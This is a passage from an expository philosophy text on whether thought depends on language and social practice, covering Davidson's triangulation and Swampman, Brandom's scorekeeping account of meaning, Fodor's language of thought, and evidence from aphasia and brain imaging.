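Davidson's later writing is harder to reconcile with her reading because it makes claims about which creatures think, not about what we can find out. In *The Second Person* (1992) he says that beliefs and intentions are "states a creature cannot be in without having the concept of intersubjective truth". In a lecture published in 1995, he says that only creatures that communicate with others can have the concept of objective truth, and that all thought requires this concept.

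Couto also considers an objection to the position she attributes to Davidson. Behaviour is always open to more than one interpretation, even when the creature speaks, so if that is a reason to doubt that dogs have beliefs, it seems to be a reason to doubt that people do too. She answers that Davidson was asking what it takes to interpret a creature, not what is going on in its head, and she allows that some readers will find this unconvincing.

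Davidson's own principles create a further problem for Couto's reading. He held that meaning includes only what someone could work out from all the relevant evidence. If he thought the same about belief, then there could be no belief that nobody could ever confirm, and the doubt Couto finds in him would turn back into a denial. Her reading fits the earlier essays well but the later ones badly. If she is right, Davidson gives no support to the parity argument's second step, because our being unable to confirm a thought does not show that it lacks content.

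### A table, two people and a sound

On Ludwig's account, triangulation also settles what a thought is about. Flies and bees both set off the same state in the frog, which made it hard to say what the state was about. Davidson's version of the problem concerns the many causes along a single causal chain.

Suppose a small boy says "tay" whenever he faces the kitchen table. The table causes the sound, but so do the light from the table, the pattern on his retinas and the carpenter who made the table. Davidson says that if we consider the boy alone, nothing in his responses, however complicated, shows that he is responding to something across the room rather than to something at the surface of his body.

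Now put his mother in the kitchen:

1. The table causes the boy to say "tay".
2. The table also causes a response in his mother, who is ready to say "table".
3. She hears "tay", finds it similar to the sound he made yesterday, and notices that he makes it when a table is there.
4. She smiles and says "Yes, table". The boy notices, so he is now responding both to the table and to her.

The boy and his mother receive different light on different retinas. If we trace the causes of their responses back, the two chains first meet at the table, so if "tay" is about anything, it is about the table. The mother's responses can also differ from the boy's. If he says "tay" to an ironing board and she does not agree, one of them could be wrong.

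Davidson did not say this is enough for thought. The triangle fixes the content of the boy's words and thoughts only when they "become complex enough to deserve the term". Two lions also form a triangle when they stalk the same gazelle and watch each other, but by Davidson's standards they are not thinking about gazelles. For that, they would have to communicate and know that they share a world.

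The lines may not pick out only the table. Ludwig describes two people who exclaim at the same moment while watching television news of a flood abroad. The screen, the signal, the studio and the flood are all common causes of their exclamations. Watching every night does not single out one of these causes, because all of them are there every night. Choosing the nearest common cause gives the wrong result, since Ludwig notes that this would be the light just in front of the screen, and the viewers are reacting to the flood. In the kitchen, the carpenter is likewise a common cause of the boy's sound and his mother's.

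In practice we choose the table because tables look alike to us and stand out from their surroundings. Davidson says this himself and attributes it partly to evolution. Ludwig replies that Davidson is no longer entitled to this answer, because he wanted to show how thoughts get their objects using only facts that we can state without mentioning minds, and what strikes people as similar is a fact about their minds. The answer also assumes that the boy sorts things as his mother does. That is safe to assume about human children but not about every possible thinker, since a creature that tracked magnetic fields might sort things quite differently.

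Appealing to what people find similar also makes the mother less important. If the boy's sense of similarity helps to pick out the table, he could use that sense without her, by walking round the table, touching it, and looking again from the door.

Claudine Verheggen, who wrote a book with Robert Myers that Ludwig reviews, tries to rescue the argument by combining the two roles of triangulation. She agrees that a solitary creature could compare its responses over time, and that merely adding a second creature changes nothing. On her view, only the thinkers themselves can settle which cause their thoughts are about, and they can do so only by talking to each other when they already have the idea of a mistake. This would answer the example of the walker on the hillside, because he would have no definite thoughts to compare until he had talked with someone.

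The argument seems circular, because the mother and the boy seem to need definite thoughts to settle what their thoughts are about. Ludwig suggests a more sympathetic reading, on which a certain pattern in how two creatures deal with each other entitles us to credit them with both definite thoughts and the idea of a mistake, and we can't credit them with one without the other. This reading avoids the circle but doesn't explain how a creature gets from having neither to having both.

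Roskies makes a related objection about the concept of objectivity. A creature can use someone else as a second viewpoint only if it already takes that person to be part of a world outside itself. She adds that nothing in the triangle seems to require speech rather than some other joint activity. Davidson held that we come to know our own minds, other minds and the world together, and that there is "little point in deciding just where thought begins". But while the boy has a mother who already thinks, the first speakers had nobody like that, so Davidson has the same trouble with the origin of language as Sellars.

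### Speakers without a shared language

The boy says "tay" and his mother says "table", yet they understand each other. Davidson thought speakers in general can communicate without using the same words. The title of *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* (1986) comes from Mrs Malaprop, a character in Sheridan's *The Rivals* who confuses similar-sounding words. She means "a nice arrangement of epithets", and the audience understands her at once.

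Davidson explains this by distinguishing two theories that a hearer has about a speaker. The hearer's prior theory is what he expects her words to mean before she speaks. His passing theory is what he takes them to mean as she speaks, once he realizes that by "epitaphs" she means epithets. She communicates successfully if he arrives at the passing theory she intended. But the passing theory fits one speaker on one occasion, so nobody could have learned it beforehand. The prior theory varies from speaker to speaker and may be wrong.

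Davidson concludes that "there is no such thing as a language", if a language is a clearly defined structure that speakers first acquire and then apply. He denied that languages such as French and English explain how people understand each other but, as Couto notes, he did not deny that they exist.

One can object that hearers usually repair the same slip in the same way without consulting each other, which suggests they are applying shared rules they cannot state. Mrs Malaprop's audience also relies on knowing how other people use "epithet". Davidson can accept that common habits make interpretation much faster and still say they are not necessary. In *The Second Person* he imagines a world with only two speakers, one of Sherpa and one of English. They could come to understand each other without talking alike, as long as each spoke in a way the other could interpret.

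On Davidson's view, a thinker needs someone who responds to the same things and whom she can interpret. She does not borrow from a stock of meanings, since there is no such stock, and unlike the road sign or Sellars's child, she does not depend on a code or rules that others already had in place. The boy does depend on his mother for something more specific, because her way of grouping things helps to fix what his sound is about, but he does not have to end up using her word for it.

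### Swampman

Interpreting other people takes time, and Davidson thought that a creature without the right past could not have thoughts, however it behaved. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), he imagines standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to recognise his friends, return their greetings in English and write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

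Davidson says that he and Swampman still differ. Swampman cannot recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them. He does not mean house by "house", because he never learned the sound in circumstances that would give it that meaning. He means nothing by any of the sounds he makes, and he has no thoughts. If this is right, one of two physically identical bodies can have thoughts while the other has none, purely because their histories differ.

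In the story, Davidson stresses that a speaker needs a history with the things their words are about. In later essays, he also requires a history with another speaker who responded to the same things. He made a similar demand of machines when he criticised Alan Turing's test, which a computer passes if its typed answers are indistinguishable from a person's.

Past communication is enough to meet the requirement. Ludwig states Davidson's conclusion as the claim that a thinker must be, or have been, in communication, so someone who learned to talk and was then shipwrecked alone would keep his thoughts. Davidson's account seems to allow Swampman to start thinking after he has lived for a while among houses and neighbours, though it doesn't specify when.

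The Swampman story fits awkwardly with Davidson's idea that we find out what people mean by interpreting them. Swampman's neighbours can interpret him as successfully as they interpreted the original Davidson, and he does everything they expect him to do. Davidson can answer that the evidence about a speaker includes what caused his words, so an interpreter who had seen the lightning would know not to interpret Swampman the same way. But Ludwig argues that we check which concepts someone has by looking at what he can do, not at his history. Ludwig is discussing whether a thinker must actually have communicated, but the point also applies to Swampman, who can do everything that Davidson could.

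If abilities are enough for thought, Swampman thinks from the start, and other people matter to thought only because the rest of us got our abilities through them. If history is necessary, the shipwrecked man still depends on the people he used to talk to for the content of his thoughts. Davidson's story does not settle which view is right, because anyone who believes that abilities are enough will say that Swampman has thoughts.

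## Brandom: content comes from holding one another to commitments

Davidson's test for thought was whether we could interpret a creature, matching its sounds with sentences of our own well enough to talk with it. In *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice*, Brandom (2015) accepts the test but also asks what creatures that pass it are doing with one another. His answer, worked out in *Making It Explicit* (1994), is that they hold one another to commitments. When someone makes a claim, the others treat her as bound by it and as owing them reasons if they ask, and her words mean what they do because of this treatment.

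Treating someone as bound by a commitment means applying a norm to her, so Brandom first asks what it takes for people to be subject to a norm. He rejects two simple answers.

### Stated rules and regular behaviour

Brandom uses an argument from Wittgenstein to reject regulism, his name for the view that people follow a norm only by consulting a rule that somebody has stated or could state. Suppose a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2, and after 1,000 the pupil writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, believing this is correct. The teacher can give her another rule that explains what "adding 2" means, but she can misapply that rule too. If applying a rule correctly always required consulting another rule, nobody could apply any rule correctly. Sellars's regress was about how a child learns her first rules, while this one would arise even for an adult who had learned every rule.

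So people must be able to get some things right or wrong without consulting a rule. Regularism tries to explain how by saying that following a rule is nothing more than behaving in a regular pattern. The trouble is that any stretch of behaviour fits more than one pattern. Suppose a child writes:

1, 2, 4

Suppose someone writes 1, 2, 4. If she is doubling, the next number is 8. If she is adding 1, then 2, then 3, the next number is 7. Say she writes 8. That fits doubling, but 1, 2, 4 and 8 are also the largest numbers of pieces you can cut a cake into with zero, one, two and three straight cuts. With a fourth cut, the most you can get is 15. So if she now writes 15, we can say that she was doubling and slipped, or that she was counting pieces of cake and got it right. However many numbers she writes, more than one rule will fit them. If following a rule were just producing a pattern, she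 could not make a mistake, because whatever she wrote would fit some rule.

A regularist might also consider what the child would write if she went on. The philosopher Saul Kripke, in his book on Wittgenstein, pointed out that people are also disposed to make errors. If the child, when tired, would write 4,095 where doubling gives 4,096, then her dispositions fit a rule that gives 4,095 at that point. We can dismiss the answer as a slip only if we already know which rule she was supposed to follow. Asking what most children would write doesn't help either, because most might make the same slip.

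Brandom looks for the norm in how people treat what others do. When the teacher crosses out the 15, for example, the child accepts the correction or argues with it. A group can treat some actions as correct and others as incorrect long before anyone states a rule, and he thinks stated rules depend on norms implicit in such practices. But the number of corrections is also finite, and much of the criticism of his account starts from there.

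### Commitment, entitlement and incompatibility

Brandom builds his account from two kinds of standing that people attribute to one another. A commitment is what someone has bound herself to, and an entitlement is her right to something. One of his examples of a commitment is the queen's shilling. In eighteenth-century England, a man who accepted this coin from a recruiting officer had enlisted. Others could then treat him as a soldier, and as a deserter if he went home, even if he had thought the coin was a gift. A cinema ticket entitles its holder to go in but does not commit him to going.

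Neither example involves making a claim, and Brandom needs such cases because he wants to explain what claims are in terms of commitment and entitlement. Someone who makes a claim commits herself to defending it against proper challenges. She also entitles her hearers to repeat it and to refer anyone who challenges them back to her.

Two claims are incompatible when commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. Brandom's example is a person who says "I will work all day tomorrow in my office" and also "I will drive you to the airport tomorrow afternoon". He is committed to both claims but entitled to neither. Brandom thinks his account handles conflicting beliefs better than theories on which the content of a belief depends on what the belief causes. Those theories have trouble with such beliefs because nobody can behave in two incompatible ways at once. But people can commit themselves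 to incompatible claims, just as they sometimes make promises that they cannot all keep.

Making one claim can also commit a speaker to others. Someone who thinks that all the yachts in the harbour are sloops will take anyone who says that a certain yacht is there to be committed to its being a sloop, whether the speaker knows this or not. Sometimes a speaker gains only an entitlement to a further claim. A red sky at sunset entitles a sailor to say that tomorrow will be fine, but it does not commit him to that claim, because the barometer may be falling.

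For Brandom, a claim's content consists in its relations to other claims. Brandom (2018) holds that to understand an utterance is to know what the speaker has committed herself to, what would entitle her to that commitment, and what is incompatible with it. Incompatibility can also explain entailment. Being a mammal entails being a vertebrate because everything that rules out being a vertebrate, such as being a squid, also rules out being a mammal. The entailment does not hold in the other direction, because being a reptile rules out being a mammal but not being a vertebrate.

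Like Sellars, Brandom adds steps from the world into language and from language into action. A parrot that squawks "That's red!" at red things may be as reliable as any human observer, but it has not committed itself to anything. People's observations, by contrast, can conflict with what they have already concluded. Brandom imagines a microbiologist who infers from a patient's symptoms that a sample contains *E. coli*, which does not hold a certain purple stain. She applies the stain and the bacteria turn purple. She now has incompatible commitments and is entitled to neither, so she has to revise something. The meanings of her words do not determine whether she should doubt the symptoms, the stain or something else.

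### Keeping score

Brandom calls the practice of keeping track of one another's commitments and entitlements scorekeeping. When a speaker makes a claim, each listener updates the score in three steps:

1. Add the claim to the speaker's commitments, along with everything that follows from it.
2. Add whatever the claim gives her a right to say.
3. Take away her right to say anything incompatible with what she is now committed to.

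Suppose Ann and Ben are standing on a pier when a large dark back breaks the surface. Ann says "That is a whale". Ben knows that she has watched whales for years, so he counts her as entitled to the claim without asking for reasons. Then the tail comes up, and it is upright, like a fish's, where a whale's would lie flat. Ben says "Its tail is upright, so it is a fish". Ann looks again and says "I take it back". Here is how Ben scores her:

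| What happens | Ann's commitments | What they rule out | Ann's entitlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: "That is a whale" | "It is a whale", "It is a mammal" | "It is a fish" | She has it, because she is usually right about whales |
| Ben: "Its tail is upright, so it is a fish" | The same | The same | She loses it unless she can answer him |
| Ann: "I take it back" | None about what the animal is | Nothing | She may now say "It is a fish" on Ben's word |

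Ann could have answered the challenge without withdrawing her claim, either by giving a reason, perhaps that she had seen the animal spout, or by referring Ben to the harbourmaster who had told her. If she had done neither and kept insisting, Ben would have stopped treating her claim as something that he or anyone else could rely on. For Brandom, losing that authority is the basic penalty for failing to defend a claim.

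When Ann withdraws her claim that the animal is a whale, she is no longer committed to its being a mammal, because that commitment was only a consequence of the claim. The withdrawal also removes what had kept her from being entitled to say that the animal is a fish, though she is not yet committed to that, since she has not said it. Brandom roughly identifies the content of a sentence with how uttering it would change any existing score.

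People keep score on themselves too, and they can undertake commitments without speaking. If Ann had been alone and silently taken the animal for a whale, she would have had the same commitments. Brandom uses such commitments to explain much of what other philosophers explain by belief. This makes "belief" ambiguous between what a person would acknowledge and what she is committed to. If Ann thinks that whales are fish, she would deny believing that the animal is a mammal. Ben would still score her as committed to its being a mammal, because he thinks that this follows from what she said.

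Scores can therefore differ between people. Suppose a girl on the pier, Cara, also thinks that whales are fish. By her score, Ann's remark committed Ann to the animal's being a fish, and Ben's reply did not challenge Ann at all. Gauker's objection to Sellars seems to apply here, since people with different beliefs will connect the same word with different claims. Brandom accepts that Ben and Cara do not attach exactly the same role to "whale". He thinks they can communicate as long as each can track what follows from a remark given the speaker's beliefs as well as their own. That explains how people with different beliefs can communicate, but it gives up the idea that understanding someone means grasping the same content she does.

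### Who has original intentionality

Brandom uses scorekeeping to distinguish original from derived content. Dennett had held that a thing has beliefs if we can successfully predict what it will do by treating it as if it had them, as people can with a chess program. Brandom agrees that having content depends on being treated in a certain way, but he thinks it matters who treats the thing that way.

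Suppose a linguist visits the harbour. She can interpret a gull's cry as "There is a fish", which may help her predict where the other gulls will fly. But the gulls do not hold the one that cried to any commitment. The cry has the content of a claim only in her interpretation, so its content is derived. When she interprets Ann and Ben, she takes them to be treating each other as committed and entitled. If she is right, what Ann and Ben do had already given "That is a whale" its content, and she has discovered it.

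Brandom claims that original intentionality belongs to participants who interpret one another, while anything that people merely interpret from outside has only derivative intentionality. In *Making It Explicit* he attributes original intentionality to communities, not to their individual members. The content of Ann's claims depends on how other people treat them, and the content of those people's claims depends in the same way on how she treats them, so nobody outside the group has to supply the content.

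One could object that the linguist still decides that Ann and Ben are keeping score, so their content derives from her. Brandom replies that she cannot interpret them this way while standing apart from them. To take Ann to have claimed something, the linguist must work out what Ann is committed to and whether Ann was entitled to say it, just as Ben does. The linguist may then rely on Ann's word or challenge it. By interpreting the group she has joined its conversation, and the test of her interpretation is how smoothly the conversation goes.

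This reply explains why the linguist is not free to choose any meaning, as the people who put up a road sign were. But it also means that recording a group's behaviour and checking the record against a definition cannot settle whether the group keeps score. Brandom says communities of extraterrestrials or computers would have to show the same structure of commitments and entitlements before they could talk with us.

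### Why nobody has the last word

If the score depends on who is keeping it, something has to stop Ann's claim from being correct merely because someone scores it that way. Brandom does not let Ann decide whether it is correct, because if whatever seemed right to her were right, she could not make a mistake.

Brandom does not let the community decide either. Whole communities have been wrong about whales, as Haugeland's objection to conventionalism implies. Brandom adds that only individual people assess anything, and they often disagree, including about who belongs to the community and who counts as an expert. A theory that lets "the community" judge Ann treats it as one large person, whose mistakes raise the same questions as Ann's.

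Brandom locates the difference between being correct and seeming correct within each participant's score. Ben records that Ann takes the animal to be a whale, while he takes it to be a fish. He can report both views at once by saying that Ann believes of that fish that it is a whale. The words "of that fish" express Ben's view of what her belief is about, and "that it is a whale" expresses Ann's view of the animal. Ann can make the same kind of report about Ben, and either of them can make one about their own past mistakes. All the participants distinguish what someone takes to be so from what is so, but they may disagree about which claims are true, and no one's score has authority over the others.

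A sceptic will reply that this gives us only many opinions, each of which its owner regards as the truth. Brandom has a further argument, which turns on what different claims rule out. Compare:

- "That is a whale."
- "Everyone, including me, takes that to be a whale."

"That is a fish" is incompatible with the first sentence but compatible with the second, since everyone might be wrong. By Brandom's standard, then, the two sentences differ in content, and anyone who concluded from universal agreement alone that the animal was a whale would be misusing the words. The norms for "whale" exist only because people hold one another to them, but under those norms a claim is not true just because everyone agrees to it.

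The argument shows that speakers like us do not mean "what we all agree on" by "true". It doesn't explain what makes everyone wrong when they have all agreed on something false. Brandom can say that the animal itself makes the claim true or false, and that people find out which by looking at its tail, as the microbiologist found out from the stain. But looking produces more claims, and other people score those claims too. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas doubted that the account explains objectivity. Brandom calls this scepticism understandable in his reply, *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*.

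### Norms that rest on norms

The teacher who crosses out the 15 has corrected the child a finite number of times, and those corrections fit many rules, just as the child's numbers do. If the norm consists in how she is disposed to correct people, the account is still regularism, applied to the teacher instead of the child. To avoid this, we have to say that her corrections can also be right or wrong, but then we have explained one norm by another.

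Brandom accepts that his account explains norms by other norms. He says we can start by explaining what it is to treat someone as committed in terms of a readiness to punish her, but that in more sophisticated practices what matters is whether people have a right to punish her. In one of his examples, members of a community may enter a certain hut only if they show a leaf from a particular tree. The others might beat anyone who enters without one, or they might bar him from the weekly festival. Barring him changes what he may do, so we can understand that penalty only if we understand the norms of the festival. Brandom sees nothing wrong with continuing to explain norms by further norms in this way, because he is not trying to derive norms from facts about behaviour.

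Brandom (2001), in *Modality, Normativity, and Intentionality*, defends starting from norms by comparing them with possibility and necessity. According to Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, philosophers who wanted to explain the mind scientifically once distrusted words such as "must" and "would" but now use them freely. Brandom thinks they were right to change, because nobody can use even a descriptive word such as "copper" without some grasp of what would happen to copper in various circumstances. He argues that, in the same way, nobody can use a descriptive word without some grasp of how people ought to use it. He concludes that norms should be as acceptable a starting point for a theory of meaning as necessity.

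Laurier also reports a response by the philosopher Gideon Rosen, who asked whether we understand norms better than meaning, and well enough to explain meaning in terms of them. Brandom's comparison does not answer this question, because an idea can be respectable without being clear enough to explain anything. The examples of the shilling and the hut are a better answer, because we seem to understand what it is to enlist, or to need a leaf, without first having a theory of what sentences mean.

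The examples help only if such norms can exist before language does. The first chapter of *Making It Explicit* argues that they can, but *Brandom on the sources of normativity* rates that chapter among the least satisfactory parts of the book. David Lauer follows the book's account stage by stage and argues that it does not meet its own condition for genuine norms at the points where Brandom says it does. In the hut example, for instance, an observer who sees people without leaves being hit could conclude that they are breaking a norm, or only that people without leaves get hit.

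One defense of Brandom is that there is no neutral answer to whether a punishment is proper. When we call one proper or improper, we are bringing our responses into line with other people's, as the members of the group do among themselves. This fits his view that an interpreter has to join the conversation. But it doesn't explain how a group that only hit people could have become one in which some blows were wrong. Sellars and Davidson left a similar question open about the first speakers.

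### Whether meaning reduces to use

Brandom often presents his theory as a way of getting from what people do to what they mean. In *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, MacFarlane (2009) distinguishes two claims he could be making. The weak claim is that concepts such as meaning and truth get their significance only through their connection with the use of language. The strong claim is that we can define the basic concepts of a theory of meaning entirely in terms of what people do and how they ought to act.

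The weak claim does not favour Brandom over his rivals. Davidson accepted it and still built his theory of meaning on truth, which he left undefined and explained by its role in making sense of speakers. Brandom says that "inferring is a kind of doing", but so is asserting, and one can treat truth as a standard for assertions. MacFarlane adds that the scorekeeping game has no place for inferring. Suppose Tom says an apple is ripe and, when challenged, says it is a Winesap and it is red. A listener who thinks red Winesaps are ripe will count Tom as entitled to his claim, even if Tom sees no connection between the colour and the ripeness. The score records what Tom has said but not whether he based one claim on the other.

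Brandom's theory would have an advantage if it supported the strong claim, but to support it he has to say what a commitment requires a person to do. When Ann says that the animal is a whale, she cannot be obliged to assert everything that follows, because infinitely many things follow and most are not worth saying. It would be circular to answer that she must show she is entitled to her commitment if someone challenges it, because this explains the commitment in terms of her entitlement to that same commitment.

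*Making It Explicit* points to a different answer when it describes commitments and entitlements as "just something to keep score with", like balls and strikes in baseball. MacFarlane observes that a strike is not a duty to do anything, although a batter with three strikes must leave. He imagines players who write sentences in the red and yellow columns of a notebook without ever using the words "commitment" and "entitlement". They would be playing the same game as Ann and Ben, and nobody would think that having a sentence in the red column was itself a duty.

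MacFarlane thinks Brandom's best hope is to start from the scorekeeper. To treat Ann as committed is, roughly, to regard oneself as having a right to penalise her unless she is entitled to her commitment. We would then need to explain, without circularity, what it is to treat her as entitled to it.

In his 2015 paper, Brandom says that when Ben treats Ann as entitled to a claim, he counts himself and others as free to repeat it, to reason from it, and to refer challengers to her. But anyone who repeats the claim undertakes the same commitment, so the description is circular. The paper also fits the weak claim better. It says that theories of meaning and theories of use are complementary, and that grasping either the concept of conceptual content or the concept of reasoning requires grasping the other. On this view, he can still hold that content depends on social practice, but he lacks an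 argument that the practice must be scorekeeping, since Davidson's theory of truth connects meaning with use about as closely.

### What a commitment requires

Laurier also doubts that a commitment is a duty, for a different reason. Brandom compares commitment and entitlement with obligation and permission. But anyone obliged to do something is also permitted to do it, whereas Ann was still committed to the animal's being a whale after she had lost her entitlement to say so. Laurier also asks whether commitment is a norm at all. Someone who says he will kill his neighbour might be committed to doing it, but it does not follow that he has any reason to.

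A similar doubt arises about what follows from a claim. Brandom says that anyone committed to the sky's being red is committed to its not being blue. Laurier answers that this shows only that one commitment comes with another, not that the first gives anyone a reason to accept the second. One would expect a theory that puts reasons at the centre of meaning to show that it does.

Brandom's comparison with promises partly answers the first point. Someone who has promised to be in two places at once is bound by both promises, even though he had no right to make both. The word "obligation" may fit this case badly, but the promises still matter to what he should do next. Similarly, Brandom says that someone with incompatible commitments ought to revise at least one of them. This modest requirement applies to Ann but not to the parrot. In *Making It Explicit*, he also warns against using the link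 between obligation and permission to define commitment to a claim in terms of entitlement.

MacFarlane's idea of a scorekeeper suggests a reply to Laurier's second point. If Ben takes Ann to be committed to the claim that an animal is a whale, he ought to take her to be committed to the claim that it is a mammal. But this "ought" governs how Ben keeps score and gives Ann no reason to believe anything. Laurier would rather connect a person's entitlements with what she acknowledges, so that being entitled to call the animal a whale would give Ann a reason to accept that it is a mammal. The norm would then apply to Ann's own thinking, whether or not Ben kept score.

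## The view that thought comes before language, and the evidence

Brandom explains Ann's thought that the animal is a whale by the commitments that she and Ben hold each other to. Many philosophers explain things in the opposite order. They start with Ann's thought about the animal and say that "whale" means what it does because she and other speakers use it to express such thoughts. Chisholm defended a version of this view against Sellars. Jerry Fodor, Paul Grice and John Searle developed it much further. Fodor argued that nobody could learn a language without already being able to think. Grice explained how words could get their meaning from thoughts, and Searle held that thoughts do not get their content from any further source.

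### Fodor on learning a first word

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the American philosopher Jerry Fodor asked what a child does when she learns a word. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To learn the word "dog" is to learn what it applies to.
2. A child learns this by forming a hypothesis, such as that people use "dog" for dogs, and testing it against what they say.
3. To form that hypothesis, she must already be able to represent dogs.
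4. She cannot represent them with the word "dog", because she has not learned it yet.
5. So she has a medium of thought before she has a public language, and this medium can already represent what her first words will mean.

Fodor called this medium the language of thought. He believed that children are born with it and that it is not English or any other language people speak. On this view, learning a first language is much like learning a second, since the child is finding words for things she can already think about. A toddler who calls the cat "dog" has guessed that the word applies to all four-legged animals, and a few corrections will lead her to a better guess.

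The argument seems to start a regress, because if using English requires an inner medium, using that medium might require another. Fodor answered that only learning requires a prior medium, and nobody learns the language of thought. He compared the mind to a computer, which translates a program into machine code before running it. The machine code needs no translation, because engineers built the machine so that the code makes it do the right things.

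Sellars started from almost the same regress as Fodor, but stopped it with trained behaviour rather than an inborn medium. He would reject the second step of Fodor's argument, because he thought a child can pick up a pattern from her parents' encouragement without guessing at anything. Fodor could reply that encouragement works only on a learner who already finds some things alike. If adults reward a child for saying "red" when she sees a tomato, she will say it when she sees a fire engine only if the two strike her as similar, and for Fodor that means she already represents their colour. Sellars denied that responding the same way to red things is enough to have the concept of red.

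Fodor held that people can learn a word only if they can already represent what it means. It follows that anyone who learns "carburettor" must have been able to represent carburettors before being told about them. Fodor could avoid this consequence if "carburettor" were short for a description made of simpler concepts, but he later argued that few words have definitions of that kind. He largely accepted the consequence, while many philosophers take it as a reason to reject one of his premises.

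Fodor also needed to explain what makes an inner symbol stand for dogs, and how someone can misapply it, without mentioning other people. In *Psychosemantics* (1987) he proposed that errors depend on correct uses. Suppose cats sometimes trigger a toddler's inner symbol for dogs because they look like dogs. If dogs did not trigger the symbol, cats would not trigger it either, but dogs would go on triggering it even if cats stopped. On Fodor's account, this makes the symbol about dogs, so the toddler is mistaken when a cat triggers it.

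If the toddler's applying her dog symbol to cats depends on her applying it to dogs, and not the reverse, she would have a norm of correctness without a community. But perhaps any furry four-legged shape triggers the symbol, in which case neither use depends on the other and she has made no mistake. We think she has made a mistake partly because we expect her to stop applying the symbol to cats when adults correct her. Fodor would say that only the direction of dependence matters, not how it arose, but other people may still be what produces it.

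### Grice and Searle on how words get their meaning

The British philosopher Paul Grice, in *Meaning* (1957), asked what a person does when she means something. In one of his examples, a man wants Mr X to know that Mr Y has been too familiar with Mrs X. He could show Mr X a photograph of the two together or draw a picture. The photograph would persuade Mr X even if he found it lying in the street. The drawing would persuade him only if he saw that the man was trying to tell him something. Grice says the man means something by drawing the picture but not by showing the photograph.

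On Grice's account, a speaker means that it is raining if she intends her hearer to believe that it is raining, intends him to recognise this intention, and intends his recognising it to be part of his reason for believing her. Roughly, a sentence has its meaning because speakers regularly use it with such intentions. The account would be circular if the intentions got their content from the sentences. Davidson objected that nobody could find out that a speaker had such detailed intentions without first interpreting her speech. Grice can accept this, because a person may have an intention that others are not yet able to discover.

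The American philosopher John Searle, in *Intentionality* (1983), describes a belief in terms of the conditions under which it would be true. Someone practising French in the shower may say "Il pleut" without thinking about the weather. When she says it to a friend who is leaving without an umbrella, she gives the sounds the same truth conditions as her belief that it is raining. The sounds borrow their content from her mind. Searle holds that her belief does not borrow its content from anything, because having beliefs is something that brains do, much as stomachs digest food. He locates original content in the brain but does not explain why a particular brain state is about rain. Fodor tries to explain this with his account of error.

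If Fodor or Searle is right, the parity argument fails at its second step. On their views, the fisherman needed other people to teach him the word "harbour", and he learned much of what he knows about harbours from them, but he could think about a harbour without their help. These philosophers argue about whether thought or language has to come first, while psychologists and neurologists have tried to find out how much people can think without language.

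### Arithmetic after the loss of grammar

Aphasia is the loss of language after brain damage. Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men in their fifties who had severe aphasia after extensive damage to the left side of the brain at least three years earlier. The men could still match most single words to pictures, but they had lost most of their grammar. When they heard "The man killed the lion" and had to choose between a picture of that and a picture of the lion killing the man, they did no better than guessing.

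Order matters in the same way in some sums, such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59, so the researchers gave the men pairs like these. They also gave them sums with brackets, such as 36 ÷ (3 × 2). The answer is 6, but anyone who ignores the brackets and works from left to right gets 24.

| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentences where order matters (of 100; guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
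| Subtractions where order matters (of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Divisions where order matters (of 40) | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Sums with brackets (of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

The three men made many mistakes on the bracket sums, but only seven came from ignoring the brackets. They could also write ever larger numbers that were still smaller than 2, or the reverse. S.O., a former university professor who had been very good at mathematics, wrote the correct number word for a pile of counters only 14 per cent of the time, but the correct digits every time. He is therefore unlikely to have calculated by silently saying number words.

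*Agrammatic but numerate* covers only arithmetic, and other studies suggest that the three men it describes are not typical. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* reports that, after a stroke, people with worse aphasia also tend to be worse at exact calculation, though not at estimating. Some of this could be because the damage reaches neighbouring parts of the brain. The three men still show that exact calculation can survive without grammar, even if the two are usually impaired together.

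The men had learned both language and arithmetic decades earlier, and Varley and her colleagues accept that number words and grammar may help children to acquire arithmetic. The men are in a position like that of Davidson's shipwrecked man, so Davidson could accept the result. Sellars could accept it too, because the digits that S.O. used so well are public symbols that can be used correctly or incorrectly, and he had learned them from teachers. His arithmetic survived the loss of his grammar, but it was still part of a social practice. Fodor's argument is about how a child learns her first words, so evidence from the three men cannot show whether it is right.

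### Brain scans and the replies to them

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, bring together a much wider range of evidence. They report that some people with severe aphasia can reason logically, work out causes, find their way around and understand what someone else believes. Imaging of healthy brains provides similar evidence. Researchers first identify the areas that respond when someone understands or produces sentences, whether spoken, written or signed. These areas respond little when the same person does mathematics, solves a logical problem or reads computer code, and other areas are active instead.

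Language can also be largely spared when thought is impaired. People with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome have intellectual disabilities, but many have close to typical language. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for any form of thought that researchers have tested. They also argue that many sentences have more than one meaning, but our thoughts do not seem ambiguous to us. Someone who says "I'm going to the bank" knows whether she means the river or the building, so her thought must contain more than the sentence does.

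Some philosophers and linguists think that the review goes too far. The philosopher Guy Dove, quoted in the New York Times (2024), grants that people can have thoughts without language but thinks that language can enhance them. When we think about democracy, he says, we might rehearse conversations about it. Watumull, in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, replies that language creates thoughts and that we use it mainly to communicate with ourselves. He bases his argument on aesthetics and the minimalist programme, an approach to grammar associated with Noam Chomsky, rather than on new experiments. Even if Watumull is right, this doesn't support the parity argument, because a language that people use mainly with themselves need not get its content from other speakers.

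The review's evidence counts heavily against the idea that thinking consists of silently producing sentences, but the views of Sellars, Davidson and Brandom do not depend on that idea. Davidson said in *Thought and Talk* that he was not claiming that every thought needs a sentence to express it. All three make claims about what gives a thought its content, and a brain scan of an adult does not show how her thoughts got their content. To find that out, we would need to know how people who never learned a language think.

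### Adults who never learned a number word

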